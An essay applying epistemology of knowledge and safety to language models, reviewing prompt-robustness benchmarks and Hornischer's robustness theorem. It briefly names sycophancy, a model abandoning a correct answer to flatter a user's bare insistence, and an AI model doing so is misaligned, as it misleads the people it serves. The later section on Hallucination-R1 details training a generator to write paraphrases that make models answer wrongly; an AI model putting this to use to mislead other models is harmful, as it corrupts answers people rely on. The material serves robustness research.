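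Nozick thought that two methods count as different only if the believer can tell them apart. Williamson and Pritchard disagree, partly because people can be mistaken about which method they are using. Whatever the right view about knowledge, a version of Nozick's requirement makes sense for the people who use a model. They can tell whether they are writing in English, so a finding that the model is reliable in English is useful to them, unlike a finding that it is reliable on some list of wordings with nothing visible in common.

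The method may also include more than the model. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) assesses an "arrangement", meaning a model together with the prompts, records, tools and checkers active for a given task. A model that changes its answer between wordings when answering from memory might answer correctly under every wording once it can search the web. Those are two different arrangements, and a good result for one is no evidence about the other. Reynolds adds that an arrangement can't include all the surrounding human practices, because information that can't reach the model's output can't correct it. Otherwise, we would credit every model with the resources of all of science.

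### Five definitions and their tests

Fierro and colleagues had to make similar choices when they adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They count a model as believing a claim if its confidence in the claim is high compared with the alternatives. They also propose a way to test four of the definitions.

| A model knows p if | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | Check its confidence in p and in what follows from p, and look for beliefs that imply p is false |
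| p is true, and the model believes it with a justification | Check its confidence in p, then trace the answer to training data that states p, or verify its reasoning |
| p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | None, because this may amount to no more than being able to state p |
| p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Trace the answer to data that the model can recognise as reliable, or to reliable text in the prompt |
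| the model's belief in p helps it make correct and relevant predictions | Apply the first test, but only to relevant consequences, and allow some errors |

Fierro and colleagues tried some of these tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so it fails the first definition. It passes the second because its step-by-step explanation was correct and included the fact that platypuses lack some features of mammals. It also passes the last, because its claim that mammals don't lay eggs is true of most mammals. The example shows that "the model knows this" can be true under one definition and false under another, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

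They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The most popular definition overall was the one from virtue epistemology, based on aiming at the truth, which 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with. It is also among the hardest to apply, because nobody has established what intellectual virtue would be in a language model. The definition based on justification was accepted by 47% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. The two groups differed more over the first definition, which 49% of philosophers rejected and 52% of computer scientists accepted. The survey question left out the requirement to believe everything that follows, so some people may have been judging a weaker definition.

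When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups accepted that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The survey is from 2024 and models have improved greatly since then, so answers to the first question may well be different today.

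None of the five definitions includes an explicit safety or sensitivity condition. Fierro and colleagues cite Nozick for justified true belief and Williamson for the view that knowledge can't be defined in terms of anything else, rather than for either condition. The first definition would rule out the model that says both "Paris" and "Lyon", because those answers contradict each other. It would not necessarily rule out the man who tossed a coin over 42 × 17, because once the coin has landed he believes only the true equation, and his beliefs may be consistent. Crispin Sartwell, whose work the definition draws on, would say that a guess is not a belief, but then the definition of belief has to exclude lucky guesses.

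None of the tests that Fierro and colleagues propose includes rewording the question as a separate step. A tester could add rewording to the first test, since any paraphrase of p follows from p, but would then have to decide which paraphrases to include.

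## Which changes to a prompt count as nearby cases

To test whether a model could easily have answered wrongly, a tester has to decide which changes to the prompt to try. Adding a space is clearly a small change, and asking about another country is clearly a large one. Translating the question or telling the model to answer as a pirate is harder to classify. If the model answers wrongly after either of these changes, someone can reasonably object that the change was too big to count.

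### Four criteria

The definition of safety suggests four criteria for a nearby case. The changed prompt should keep the same question, evidence and method, and it should be one that could easily have occurred in real use.

Rewording a prompt without changing the question is surprisingly hard. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of models that operate software tools, reports that one of its own rewordings changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure". Variance is the square of standard deviation, so if the standard deviation of some exam marks is 3, the variance is 9. A model that answers 3 to the first wording and 9 to the second has answered two different questions correctly, so it has not flipped. Such changes in meaning can be common when models write the paraphrases. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) hand-checked fifty paraphrases from each of three models and found that 96% of GPT-OSS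 20B's matched the original question in meaning, but only 62% of Gemma 3 27B's did.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. This test works for the typos and stray spaces the paper mostly studies, but it is too weak as a general rule, because "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" have the same correct answer. The amount of altered text is also a poor guide to whether meaning survives. In *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 prompt perturbations, Tran (2026) compared this amount with a judge model's verdicts on whether the meaning had survived and found only a weak relationship (a rank correlation of −0.37).

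*Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief* (Whiting 2018) supports holding the evidence fixed, because it makes safety relative to evidence. It is safe to believe p on evidence E if p is true in all the nearby worlds in which E is true. What the person would believe on different evidence is irrelevant. A model's evidence comes partly from its training and partly from the prompt. Keeping the weights fixed keeps the evidence from training fixed, so the tester only has to check what evidence the new prompt adds.

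A change to a prompt can alter the model's method while leaving the question and the evidence the same. Adding "think step by step", for example, gives the model no new evidence but changes how it reaches its answer. A wrong answer reached by one method doesn't show that the other method is unsafe.

The last criterion requires that a change "could easily have occurred", which is stricter than requiring that it "could have occurred". Tran marks a perturbation as in scope if it is a natural change that a real user could produce, but the list includes swapping Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which hardly anyone does by accident. Similarly, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) has a model write confusing paraphrases, with double negatives or archaic language, that few people would use to ask the same question.

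Which prompts count as nearby also depends on whose use the tester has in mind. With millions of users, somebody will eventually type almost anything. The 3:16 AM article on Hawthorne explains that if every case with some chance of happening counts as close, tiny risks rule out nearly all knowledge of the future. A better standard is whether the user in question, or someone much like her, could easily have typed the prompt.

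### Eight kinds of change

| Change | Same question? | Same evidence? | Same method? | Could easily occur? | Nearby case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and typos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of answer options | Nearly always | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Usually | Yes | Yes | If people write that way | Usually |
| Irrelevant context | Yes | If it really is irrelevant | Yes | Often | Usually |
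| Translation | Usually | Yes | Disputed | For bilingual users | Disputed |
| Assigned persona | Depends on the persona | Yes | Disputed | Sometimes | Depends on the persona |
| Social pressure | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | If the user gives no reasons |
| Misleading evidence | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not |

Formatting changes and typos are the strongest candidates for nearby cases, because anyone can type an extra space by accident. Tran lists a dozen cases in which such a slip changed a model's answer from right to wrong. In one, a model chose a brick wall when asked which of several objects is opaque, but chose stained glass windows when the question contained doubled spaces.

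These slips also seem to reduce accuracy more than paraphrases do. Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful variation of each kind and averaged the loss of accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of 2025, changes to words, such as typos and missing spaces, reduced accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points, while paraphrases reduced it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the losses were 9.3 and 5.7 points. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Paraphrases written by people could reduce accuracy more.

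Changing the order of the answer options doesn't change the question, though options like "both A and B" need rewriting. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gave its most common answer across different versions of a question. On questions with a fixed answer, the average was 94% for paraphrases but only 49% for reordered options. A model that always picks the same option will give a different letter when that option moves, so the scorer has to translate letters back into options. Kamal and colleagues mention this step for relabelled options but not for reordered ones, so the true effect of reordering may be smaller.

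A prompt with added context is a nearby case if the context is truly irrelevant. The clearest test is to add words that couldn't bear on the question, because the errors they cause can't be justified as a response to new information. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that random additions lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested, by about 7% for GPT-5-nano and 22% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, though for one small model the drop was not statistically significant.

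Other additions are harder to classify. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) describes an earlier study that added irrelevant patient details to medical questions and found that stereotyped details swayed some models, though they would not have misled human clinicians. But a patient's age or sex is often relevant to a diagnosis, so a tester needs a doctor to say when it isn't. People who put a passage before a question also usually expect it to help. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models answered with low confidence when given irrelevant evidence. Some hesitation may be reasonable if the user seems to think the passage contains the answer, but a wrong answer such as "Lyon" would not be.

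### Translation and personas

The model described earlier names the capital of France correctly in English but sometimes wrongly in Welsh. The Welsh error arguably counts against its English answer, because the question and the weights are the same and knowledge is not normally tied to a language. A bilingual woman who knows that Paris is the capital of France knows it whichever language you ask her in. If she could answer only in English, we might suspect that she had just memorised a sentence.

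On the other hand, the two answers may have different sources. The model may have seen the fact thousands of times in English and hardly ever in Welsh, so asking it in Welsh is more like asking a second, less well-read person. Williamson distinguishes ways of forming beliefs finely enough to support this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf are normally different bases for belief, even though both involve sight. On that view, a model that misreads Welsh could still know things in English.

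The fourth criterion settles many practical cases but does not resolve this dispute. Someone who speaks only English could not easily have asked in Welsh, so the Welsh error is remote for her. For a bilingual user, the error is close unless Williamson's fine division excludes it. A company that offers the same assistant in both languages should test it in both and report the results separately, because an average would not describe its performance in either language.

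Round-trip translation, in which a tester translates a question into Welsh and back into English, produces a paraphrase. The model being tested still reads English, so its method hasn't changed, but the translation may have changed the question.

Whether adding a persona produces a nearby case depends on the persona. "You are a geography teacher" should not change the answer to a question about the capital of France. "Answer as a medieval monk would" substantially changes a question about the planets, because the question becomes what a monk would have said, and a false answer may then be the right one. When Tran put a persona or an emotional plea before a prompt, a judge model often classified the result as a different message.

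Personas are difficult to classify when the prompt asks only for a change of style but the model also changes the content of its answer. Suppose a model told to talk like a pirate says that the capital of France is Marseille. The user asked only for pirate language and could easily believe the answer. If the persona gives no reason to expect falsehoods, the tester should count the error, even though one could defend the model by comparing it to an actor, whose false lines don't show what he believes.

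### Misleading evidence and social pressure

Suppose the prompt includes a convincing but false news story that France has moved its capital to Lyon, and the model answers "Lyon". Philosophers call information like this a defeater, because it takes away one's reason to keep believing something. A well-informed person who had been out of touch for a month might also change her mind after reading the story, and we wouldn't conclude that she had never known the capital.

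Whiting's version of safety gives this result, because a mistake based on the story doesn't affect whether a belief formed without the story was safe. *KScope* (2025) similarly separates the two situations by classifying what a model knows first without any supplied text, then with it.

However, Harman's newspaper reader missed the false denials only by luck, and they seem to threaten his knowledge even though he never saw them. If a model's web search could easily have returned the false story, its correct answer was lucky in the same way. So misleading evidence that a tester invents doesn't count against the original answer, but misleading evidence that the model would often meet in use might, at least for someone who accepts adherence.

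Not every false statement is a good reason to change one's mind. An anonymous comment claiming that Lyon is the capital of France shouldn't outweigh the enormous number of texts from which the model learned about Paris. A model that changes its answer because of the comment is responding to evidence, but badly. One way to separate good responses from bad ones is to show careful people the same material, tell them how reliable it is, and ask whether they would change their answer.

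Social pressure is when a user insists on an answer without giving a reason, as in "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon, but what is the capital of France?" Her sincere opinion is some evidence, since people are more often right than wrong about capitals, but it is far too weak to justify switching from Paris to Lyon, and a model that switches is flattering her. Since users make such remarks all the time, bare insistence belongs among the nearby cases. If she gives an argument, the case becomes more like misleading evidence. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title, and challenges models with philosophical arguments, for example from Hobbes and Kuhn.

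The timing of the user's pressure matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a world can be close at one time and distant at another, and that safety depends on which worlds are close when the person forms the belief. If the user puts her doubt in the original question, a wrong answer is evidence about how the model answers such questions. If the model first answers "Paris" and changes its answer only after she objects three times, the change shows that it will abandon a correct answer, but is weaker evidence that the first answer was unsafe.

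### How small changes add up

A tester can apply the first criterion to each change and still end up with a different question. Consider this chain:

1. What is the capital of Canada?
2. What is Canada's capital city?
3. What is Canada's chief city?
4. What is Canada's main city?
5. What is Canada's biggest city?

Each question is a fair paraphrase of the one before, but the answer to the first is Ottawa and the answer to the last is Toronto. People could argue about the third and fourth. Whiting illustrates a related point about safety with shops. Even if all the nearby shops have milk, the shops near those shops might not.

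Repeated translation can change the facts in a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, translate an English news item into Thai and back a hundred times. The original reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined after a large rock fell off it. By the fiftieth, the bus had received compensation because a rock had hit it, and by the hundredth, the compensation had gone to a small car. The model usually lost facts more slowly when it translated through French, German or Dutch.

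In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on. With greedy decoding, the chains typically fell into a loop after a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, about two-thirds or more of the chains were still producing new sentences after 450 rounds, though a new sentence can have the same meaning as an earlier one. A tester can avoid most drift in meaning by comparing each paraphrase with the original question instead of with the previous paraphrase.

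That doesn't solve the whole problem, because another user could have started with question 3, and for her the close questions are 2 and 4. A single rule about how much variation every answer should survive has to work for her as well.

### Hornischer's result

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that no such rule can work if it fixes one distance for every input. He calls two inputs similar if the distance between them is less than some fixed amount ε. A model shows a behaviour φ robustly on an input if it shows φ on every similar input, which he writes □φ. He then supposes that we trust a behaviour only if it is robust wherever it occurs:

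φ → □φ, on every input

Let φ stand for answering "Ottawa", and suppose ε is large enough that each question in the chain is similar to the next. The argument is then as follows.

1. The model answers "Ottawa" to question 1.
2. The behaviour is robust wherever it occurs, so the model also answers "Ottawa" to every similar question, including question 2.
3. The behaviour now occurs on question 2, so it must be robust there too, and the model answers "Ottawa" to question 3.
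4. By the same reasoning it answers "Ottawa" to question 4, and then to question 5, where the answer is wrong.

The model must therefore show the behaviour on all the inputs that such chains link, or on none. Hornischer's main example is a system that reads handwritten digits, where a series of tiny pixel changes can turn a picture of a 2 into a picture of a 7. One can't change a word by an arbitrarily tiny amount, but that doesn't exempt prompts from the argument. He points out that it works for any similarity relation, provided that chains of similar inputs connect all the inputs.

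Testers have good reason to score correctness instead of sameness. Safety requires a model to avoid false answers, not to give the same answer to different questions. A model that answers "Ottawa" at the start of the chain and "Toronto" at the end can still avoid false answers. But the argument applies to correctness too. If φ is answering correctly, and every correct answer has to be robust, then a model that gets one prompt right must get every linked prompt right.

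It follows that any model that is right on some linked prompts and wrong on others must have a correct answer next to a mistake. Better training can reduce the number of these fragile answers, but can't remove them all unless the model becomes perfect or always wrong. This doesn't show that any particular answer is fragile, however. Nearly all of a model's correct answers could still be safe, and the fragile ones may not be the ones people rely on.

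Hornischer compares his argument to one that Williamson uses against the idea that we can always know our own mental states. Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds. In his example, a woman feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she feels hot only by noon. If feeling cold is luminous, then at dawn she can know that she feels cold. For that knowledge to be reliable, she must also feel cold a millisecond later, when her state is almost the same. Repeating this step implies that she feels cold at noon, which is false.

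Williamson concludes that feeling cold is not luminous, so at some point the person in his example feels cold but is not in a position to know it. His conclusion allows that she knows she is cold at other times, such as dawn, when she is far from any moment at which she would be wrong. Likewise, the natural lesson for models is that a correct answer need not amount to knowledge, though many correct answers may.

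### Four principles that conflict

The chain argument works only if inputs are linked, which a defender of fixed distances might deny. Hornischer's main theorem uses four principles that seem reasonable and does not require inputs to be linked.

- **Factivity:** if a model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows it on that input.
- **Robustness:** if a behaviour is trustworthy, the model shows it robustly wherever it shows it at all.
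- **Countermodels:** if a model sometimes fails to show a trustworthy behaviour, there is some input on which it robustly fails to show it.
- **Moore-closure:** if φ is trustworthy, then so is "either the model shows φ here, or it robustly doesn't".

The last is the least familiar. Hornischer's idea is that if we trust a model when it answers "Ottawa", we should also be able to trust that a trivial change to a prompt it now answers differently won't make it answer "Ottawa".

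The four principles together rule out any boundary between inputs that produce the behaviour φ and inputs that don't. If there were such a boundary, the model would fail to show φ on some input but show it on a similar one, so a small change could trick it. Moore-closure makes the absence of such tricks a trustworthy behaviour, and Countermodels then requires an input on which the model is robustly open to being tricked. The model would not show φ on any input similar to that one. But because that input is itself open to a trick, the model would have to show φ on some similar input, which is a contradiction.

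A model that answers different questions differently must have boundaries between its answers, so we have to give something up. What we give up depends on the meaning of "robustly", and Hornischer discusses three readings.

### Three readings of robustness

The uniform reading, used in the chain argument, applies the same distance ε to every input. It satisfies all four principles, so it allows no boundary within any group of linked inputs. It suits tasks with well-separated classes, but not ordinary language, which has too many intermediate cases like "chief city".

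On the non-uniform reading, each input needs only some distance within which the behaviour stays the same, and that distance can shrink towards zero near a boundary. This reading allows boundaries and gives up Countermodels. Hornischer thinks it is too weak, because typical image classifiers would count as robust however badly they were trained. It is weaker still for prompts, because every answer would count as robust. The smallest possible change to a written prompt is one character, so any distance smaller than that includes only the prompt itself.

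The probabilistic reading replaces the sharp cut-off with probabilities, which are high for similar inputs and low for dissimilar ones. A behaviour is robust if its total probability is above some threshold. This reading can also avoid the impossible result by giving up Countermodels.

We can apply a small example of Hornischer's to prompts. Suppose a model answers a common wording correctly and an odd wording incorrectly. Someone who typed the common wording had a 3/4 chance of typing it and a 1/4 chance of typing the odd one, while someone who typed the odd wording was equally likely to have typed either. With a threshold of 2/3, the correct answer to the common wording is robust, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. The mistake on the odd wording is not robust, because the chance of error there is only 1/2.

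Closeness is not symmetrical in this example, which seems right for prompts. A lawyer who asked a question in legal language could easily have asked it plainly, but a child who asked it plainly could not easily have used legal language. The 3:16 AM article reports that Hawthorne also sees reasons to drop symmetry from safety, though his reasons concern sceptical cases such as brains in vats.

The probabilistic reading suits prompts best, if the weights are based on how people actually write. It is the only one of the three that uses the fourth criterion directly, and it gives a mistake on a bizarre wording less weight than a mistake on a common one. But it has several drawbacks. It doesn't preserve Factivity in full, because a model with a high probability of being right can still be wrong on this occasion, so a tester has to check the actual answer separately. Two answers can each pass the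 threshold when their combination doesn't. The reading is also too lenient for Sosa's or Williamson's version of safety.

It is nearer to Pritchard's version, though a tester who follows him cannot allow any errors on wordings the user was very likely to type. Choosing those wordings and setting the threshold both take judgment.

### Whether a rewording is a possible world

Someone could object that none of this concerns possible worlds. A tester types the second wording in the actual world, into the same system, a minute after the first. She learns that the model, like a calculator, gives different outputs for different inputs.

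The objection is right that a string of words is not a possible world. The relevant world is one in which this user, with the same purpose and at about the same time, typed the other wording. But the tester's experiment is good evidence about that world. To find out whether a glass would have broken if dropped, we might drop another glass from the same box and hope the two are alike. The evidence is better with a model, because the tester can use the same weights and settings. If decoding is greedy and the rest of the input is identical, the model should give the tester the answer the user would have got.

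The experiment shows only how the model would have answered a given wording, not whether the user could easily have typed it. Whether a wording counts as a nearby case depends on the user, as with the Welsh question, and on the setting, since people make more typos on a phone than in an exam paper. Testers who publish a list of wordings should therefore describe the users they have in mind.

The model's weights could have been different as well as the prompt. Hornischer allows an input to be part of a larger state that includes the weights, so one could ask whether the model would have answered correctly if its developer had fed it the same training data in a different order. That could easily have happened, arguably more easily than some of the paraphrases that testers use. Whether it bears on safety depends on how we describe the method. If the method is answering with these particular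 weights, a model with other weights uses a different method, and its mistakes don't count. Those mistakes do count if the method is answering as a model trained in this way. Testers who keep the weights fixed are using the first description, so even a perfect score leaves open whether the training could easily have produced a model that gets the answer wrong.

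## Adversarial prompts and the fake-barn problem

Testers often find a model's mistakes by running a program that tries many rewordings of a question and keeps those that produce a wrong answer, instead of collecting wordings that people use. Machine-learning researchers call inputs found this way adversarial. Such a search can show that some rewording makes the model answer wrongly, but it is less clear whether that counts against the model's correct answer to the ordinary question. Philosophers have argued about a similar case since the 1970s.

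### Henry and the barns

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son. He sees a barn in full view and correctly calls it a barn. Most of us would say that he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry hasn't passed any of them yet, but if a façade had stood on that spot, he would have taken it for a barn. Goldman thinks we would now be strongly inclined to say that Henry doesn't know it is a barn.

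Henry's eyes work, and the barn itself causes his belief, whereas the woman who looked at the stopped clock relied on a broken instrument. Henry is lucky only in where he happened to look. Pritchard calls this environmental luck because it comes from misleading surroundings, not from a fault in how the person formed the belief.

Plain safety doesn't obviously rule out Henry's knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if "that" refers to this particular building, there is no close world in which it isn't a barn. Henry could easily have been wrong about other buildings, but those mistakes count against him only on the globalised version of safety. The same is true of the model's switch from "Paris" to "Lyon".

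When a model is tested, the ordinary question corresponds to the real barn and the rewordings that cause wrong answers correspond to the façades. For example, a user asks for the capital of France and gets "Paris", unaware that several other wordings of her question would have produced "Lyon".

The comparison makes the model's errors look more excusable than they are, though. Nobody on the road can tell a façade from a real barn, so Henry's mistake would not reflect badly on his eyesight. But a careful reader can see that a fair rewording is still a question about the capital of France, so a model that gets it wrong has misread a question it should have been able to understand.

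Another of Goldman's examples fits better. Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly identifies her, but he often mistakes her twin, Trudy, for her. Other people may be able to tell the twins apart, so the weakness is Sam's own. But this weakness stops him from knowing that he has seen Judy only if Trudy's presence is a relevant possibility. If Trudy lives on another continent and never visits, he may still know that he has seen Judy.

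### How near the traps must be

Goldman asks whether it would matter if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single façade had once stood there and was now gone. He doesn't settle the question, but he points out that Henry could be looking at a fake even if his district had no façades, because someone could always have built one. The façades in his district make that possibility relevant. Similarly, a tester who discovers a harmful rewording has not made a user any more likely to type it.

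So the existence of a prompt that makes the model fail can't be enough to show that it doesn't know the answer. A question can be worded in a practically unlimited number of ways, and a long enough search might find a failure for almost any answer. If one failure were enough, whether the model knew the capital of France would depend on how long the tester kept searching.

It is much harder to say how near the traps have to be. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the concept of knowledge, before philosophers shaped it, perhaps never supported a stable verdict against Henry. Suppose the façades are all in the next valley, and Henry chose this road by tossing a coin. Or suppose the district has one façade and a thousand real barns. Many people will be less sure in these cases that Henry lacks knowledge, but they will struggle to say at what point their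 confidence drops.

The likelihood that someone will send the harmful prompt may not settle the matter. Goldman mentions both likelihood and similarity to the actual situation as things that lead people to take an alternative seriously. Pritchard argues that an unlikely alternative can still be very similar to the actual situation, and his standard example is a lottery. A ticket holder is very unlikely to win, but the world in which she wins is close, because only a few numbered balls have to fall differently. That is why he thinks she can't know that her ticket has lost just by considering the odds.

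Prompts can differ in the same way. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly when it contains a certain typing error, and also when it is phrased in forty words with a double negative and archaic verbs. One user in a million would write each version. A slip of the finger is enough to produce the first, but most users would need a reason to write the second. On Pritchard's view, only the first is a close error for an ordinary user. A tester who weights wordings purely by how often people use them would treat the two alike.

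Frequencies are also misleading because almost any exact wording of a long question is rare, and even the user's own prompt may be one nobody has typed before. A better question is whether she could easily have written a prompt with the feature that causes the error, such as a double negative.

Other people can also make it easy for a wording that causes errors to reach the model, even if the user would never have typed it herself. Someone setting a quiz might make the questions confusing on purpose, or an app might rewrite every question before passing it to the model.

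### What ordinary people say about Henry

The fake-barn case better supports a strict standard for models if people agree that Henry doesn't know. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues presented a version of the case to 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. In it, a tornado has destroyed most of the houses in a district, and the townspeople have put up façades to keep attracting tourists. Gerald points at a house that survived and says "That's a house." He also points out a cow, and no fake cows are mentioned.

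Some participants rated whether Gerald knew he had seen a house, and others whether he knew he had seen a cow, on a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). After excluding people who misunderstood the story, Colaço and colleagues found average ratings of 4.1 for the house and 5.1 for the cow. In a second version, where Gerald had already passed many façades, the ratings were 4.5 and 5.2, so there was no sign that more fakes made people less willing to say he knew. The façades seem to have raised some doubts, but most people still leaned towards saying he knew.

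Later studies broadly agree. Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, used the version with many façades and found that 65.8% of 395 people credited Gerald with knowledge. They did not replicate Colaço and colleagues' finding that people over 30 were more doubtful, and they note that earlier attempts had also failed. Turri, in *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases*, found that people tend to attribute knowledge even across repeated encounters with fakes.

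The results vary, however. Colaço and colleagues describe a study by Wright in which only a minority of participants said the man in the fake-barn story knew he was seeing a barn if they had just read a clear case of knowing or not knowing. Colaço and colleagues speculate that Wright's story made the luck more obvious, because every barn was fake except the one the man was looking at.

These findings weaken the argument from Henry's case to models, although a survey can't settle what knowledge requires. If a tester says that a model doesn't know the capital of France because similar prompts would fool it, she can't assume that her readers will share that intuition. But Turri thinks people attribute knowledge on the basis of ability. Gerald's eyesight is fine, and people might be less willing to attribute knowledge to a model that fails when the question contains a double negative.

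### A model trained to write harmful paraphrases

*Hallucination-R1*, from September 2026, describes a way to mass-produce such traps for factual questions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. They started from about 7,000 questions that a copy of the model without this training answered correctly.

They trained the generator with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. For each question, the generator writes a group of paraphrases and learns from how each one scores compared with the others. The training has two stages.

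1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each paraphrase means the same as the original question. If not, it scores 0. If so, it scores 1 point, plus up to about 1 more for being unlike the other paraphrases in its group.
2. The untrained copy now answers each paraphrase, and DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the correct one. A wrong answer adds 2 points to the paraphrase's score and a partial match adds 1. If the answer is still correct, the paraphrase scores 0.

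In the second stage, then, a perfectly good paraphrase earns nothing unless it does some damage.

The researchers then tried the generator on other models and three sets of factual questions, using only questions each model had first answered correctly. The models answered without random sampling, so chance could not explain a changed answer. An error counted only if DeepSeek-V3 accepted the paraphrase as equivalent. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of questions on which a single paraphrase caused an error, and the second is the share on which at least one of five did.

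| Model answering | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% / 86.7% | 37.6% / 82.2% | 48.0% / 87.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% / 71.1% | 36.5% / 80.9% | 55.1% / 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% / 50.3% | 49.8% / 65.4% | 41.9% / 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |

With five attempts, the generator broke most of the small models' correct answers, but no more than about a quarter of GPT-5's. GPT-5 had first answered 55% of SimpleQuestions correctly, compared with 21% for Qwen2.5-3B, so its correct answers probably included more obscure facts, making its test harder in that respect. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may do better still.

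GPT-5's errors were also concentrated in certain questions. If every paraphrase of every SimpleQuestions item had independently had a 9.9% chance of causing an error, GPT-5 would have failed about 41% of the questions at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.901⁵). It actually failed 26%, and some of those repeatedly. On the other 74%, five attempts to confuse the model produced no error that counted, so its answers were not fragile in general.

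If all these paraphrases were nearby cases, Williamson's version of safety would imply that GPT-5 lacked knowledge on the 26%. But few people would word a question in the confusing style specified in the generator's instructions. Those instructions account for much of the generator's success. DeepSeek-V3, given the same instructions and no special training, tripped up Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA with 50.8% of single paraphrases and 84.5% of sets of five, against 45.5% and 85.8% for the trained generator. Anyone with access to a strong model can therefore produce such paraphrases easily, which matters if someone wants to mislead a model.

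### Mistakes by the automatic judge

A search for harmful paraphrases also selects for the judge's mistakes. If a paraphrase subtly changes the question and DeepSeek-V3 fails to detect the change, the model being tested may answer the new question correctly. The judge will still mark that answer wrong because it doesn't fit the original question, and the generator will be rewarded. Allowing five attempts gives the judge five chances to make this mistake.

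The researchers had graduate students check 500 paraphrases of 100 TruthfulQA questions. The students, judging one paraphrase per question, accepted 83% as equivalent, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% across the whole set. These rates are close, but they don't show that the students and DeepSeek-V3 accepted the same paraphrases.

If the judge, DeepSeek-V3, wrongly accepted four paraphrases in every hundred, and all four led to answers marked wrong, these mistakes would explain most of GPT-5's 6.2% error rate on TruthfulQA but very little of Qwen2.5-3B's 48%. The large gap between the two models would therefore remain, but GPT-5's true error rate is uncertain. The judge can also cause errors to be missed, because a good paraphrase that it wrongly rejects can never count as an error.

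The students saw only the questions, so they did not check whether the answers had been marked correctly. PopQA marked answers by matching text, which can count a correct answer as wrong if it is phrased unexpectedly. A tester should have people read both the paraphrase and the answer before treating a failure found by search as a flip.

### Falsehoods that the question takes for granted

Some misleading prompts don't have to be searched for, because users write them by accident. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied these in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model built mainly for Italian. They took 25 facts and introduced a falsehood about each in five ways. Four stated the falsehood openly, for example by citing an invented source or claiming that everyone agrees, and then asked for the truth. The fifth presupposed it, as in "How many inhabitants does London,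 capital of France, have?"

The model made errors on 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but on only one to four when the prompt asserted it openly. It correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises. Apparently it could often correct a falsehood when the user raised the subject, but let it pass when the user took it for granted.

The experiment doesn't show that presupposition alone made the difference. Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical across the five versions, but the London version asks for a population, not for the capital of France. A person who knows the capital might ignore the slip and give London's population. Other prompts did ask about the fact itself, and the model also failed on one of these, "Who composed Verdi's Barber of Seville?", where the answer is Rossini. The scoring was automatic and could not recognise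 negation or paraphrase, so the figure of 18 is approximate, though the gap is large.

Davide and Collovà also looked for the correct names inside the model, using a technique that translates its internal activity into words. In all 18 cases, the correct name was among the ten most prominent words at some late stage of processing. They then took 25 failures of this kind, including those 18, and removed the part of the activity associated with the false name. Human annotators judged that this corrected 11 answers and made three worse. Removing a random part of the activity instead corrected none.

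So the model had not simply lost the fact. But mentioning a French capital might make "Paris" appear by association, whether or not the model believes anything about London. The name's presence is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

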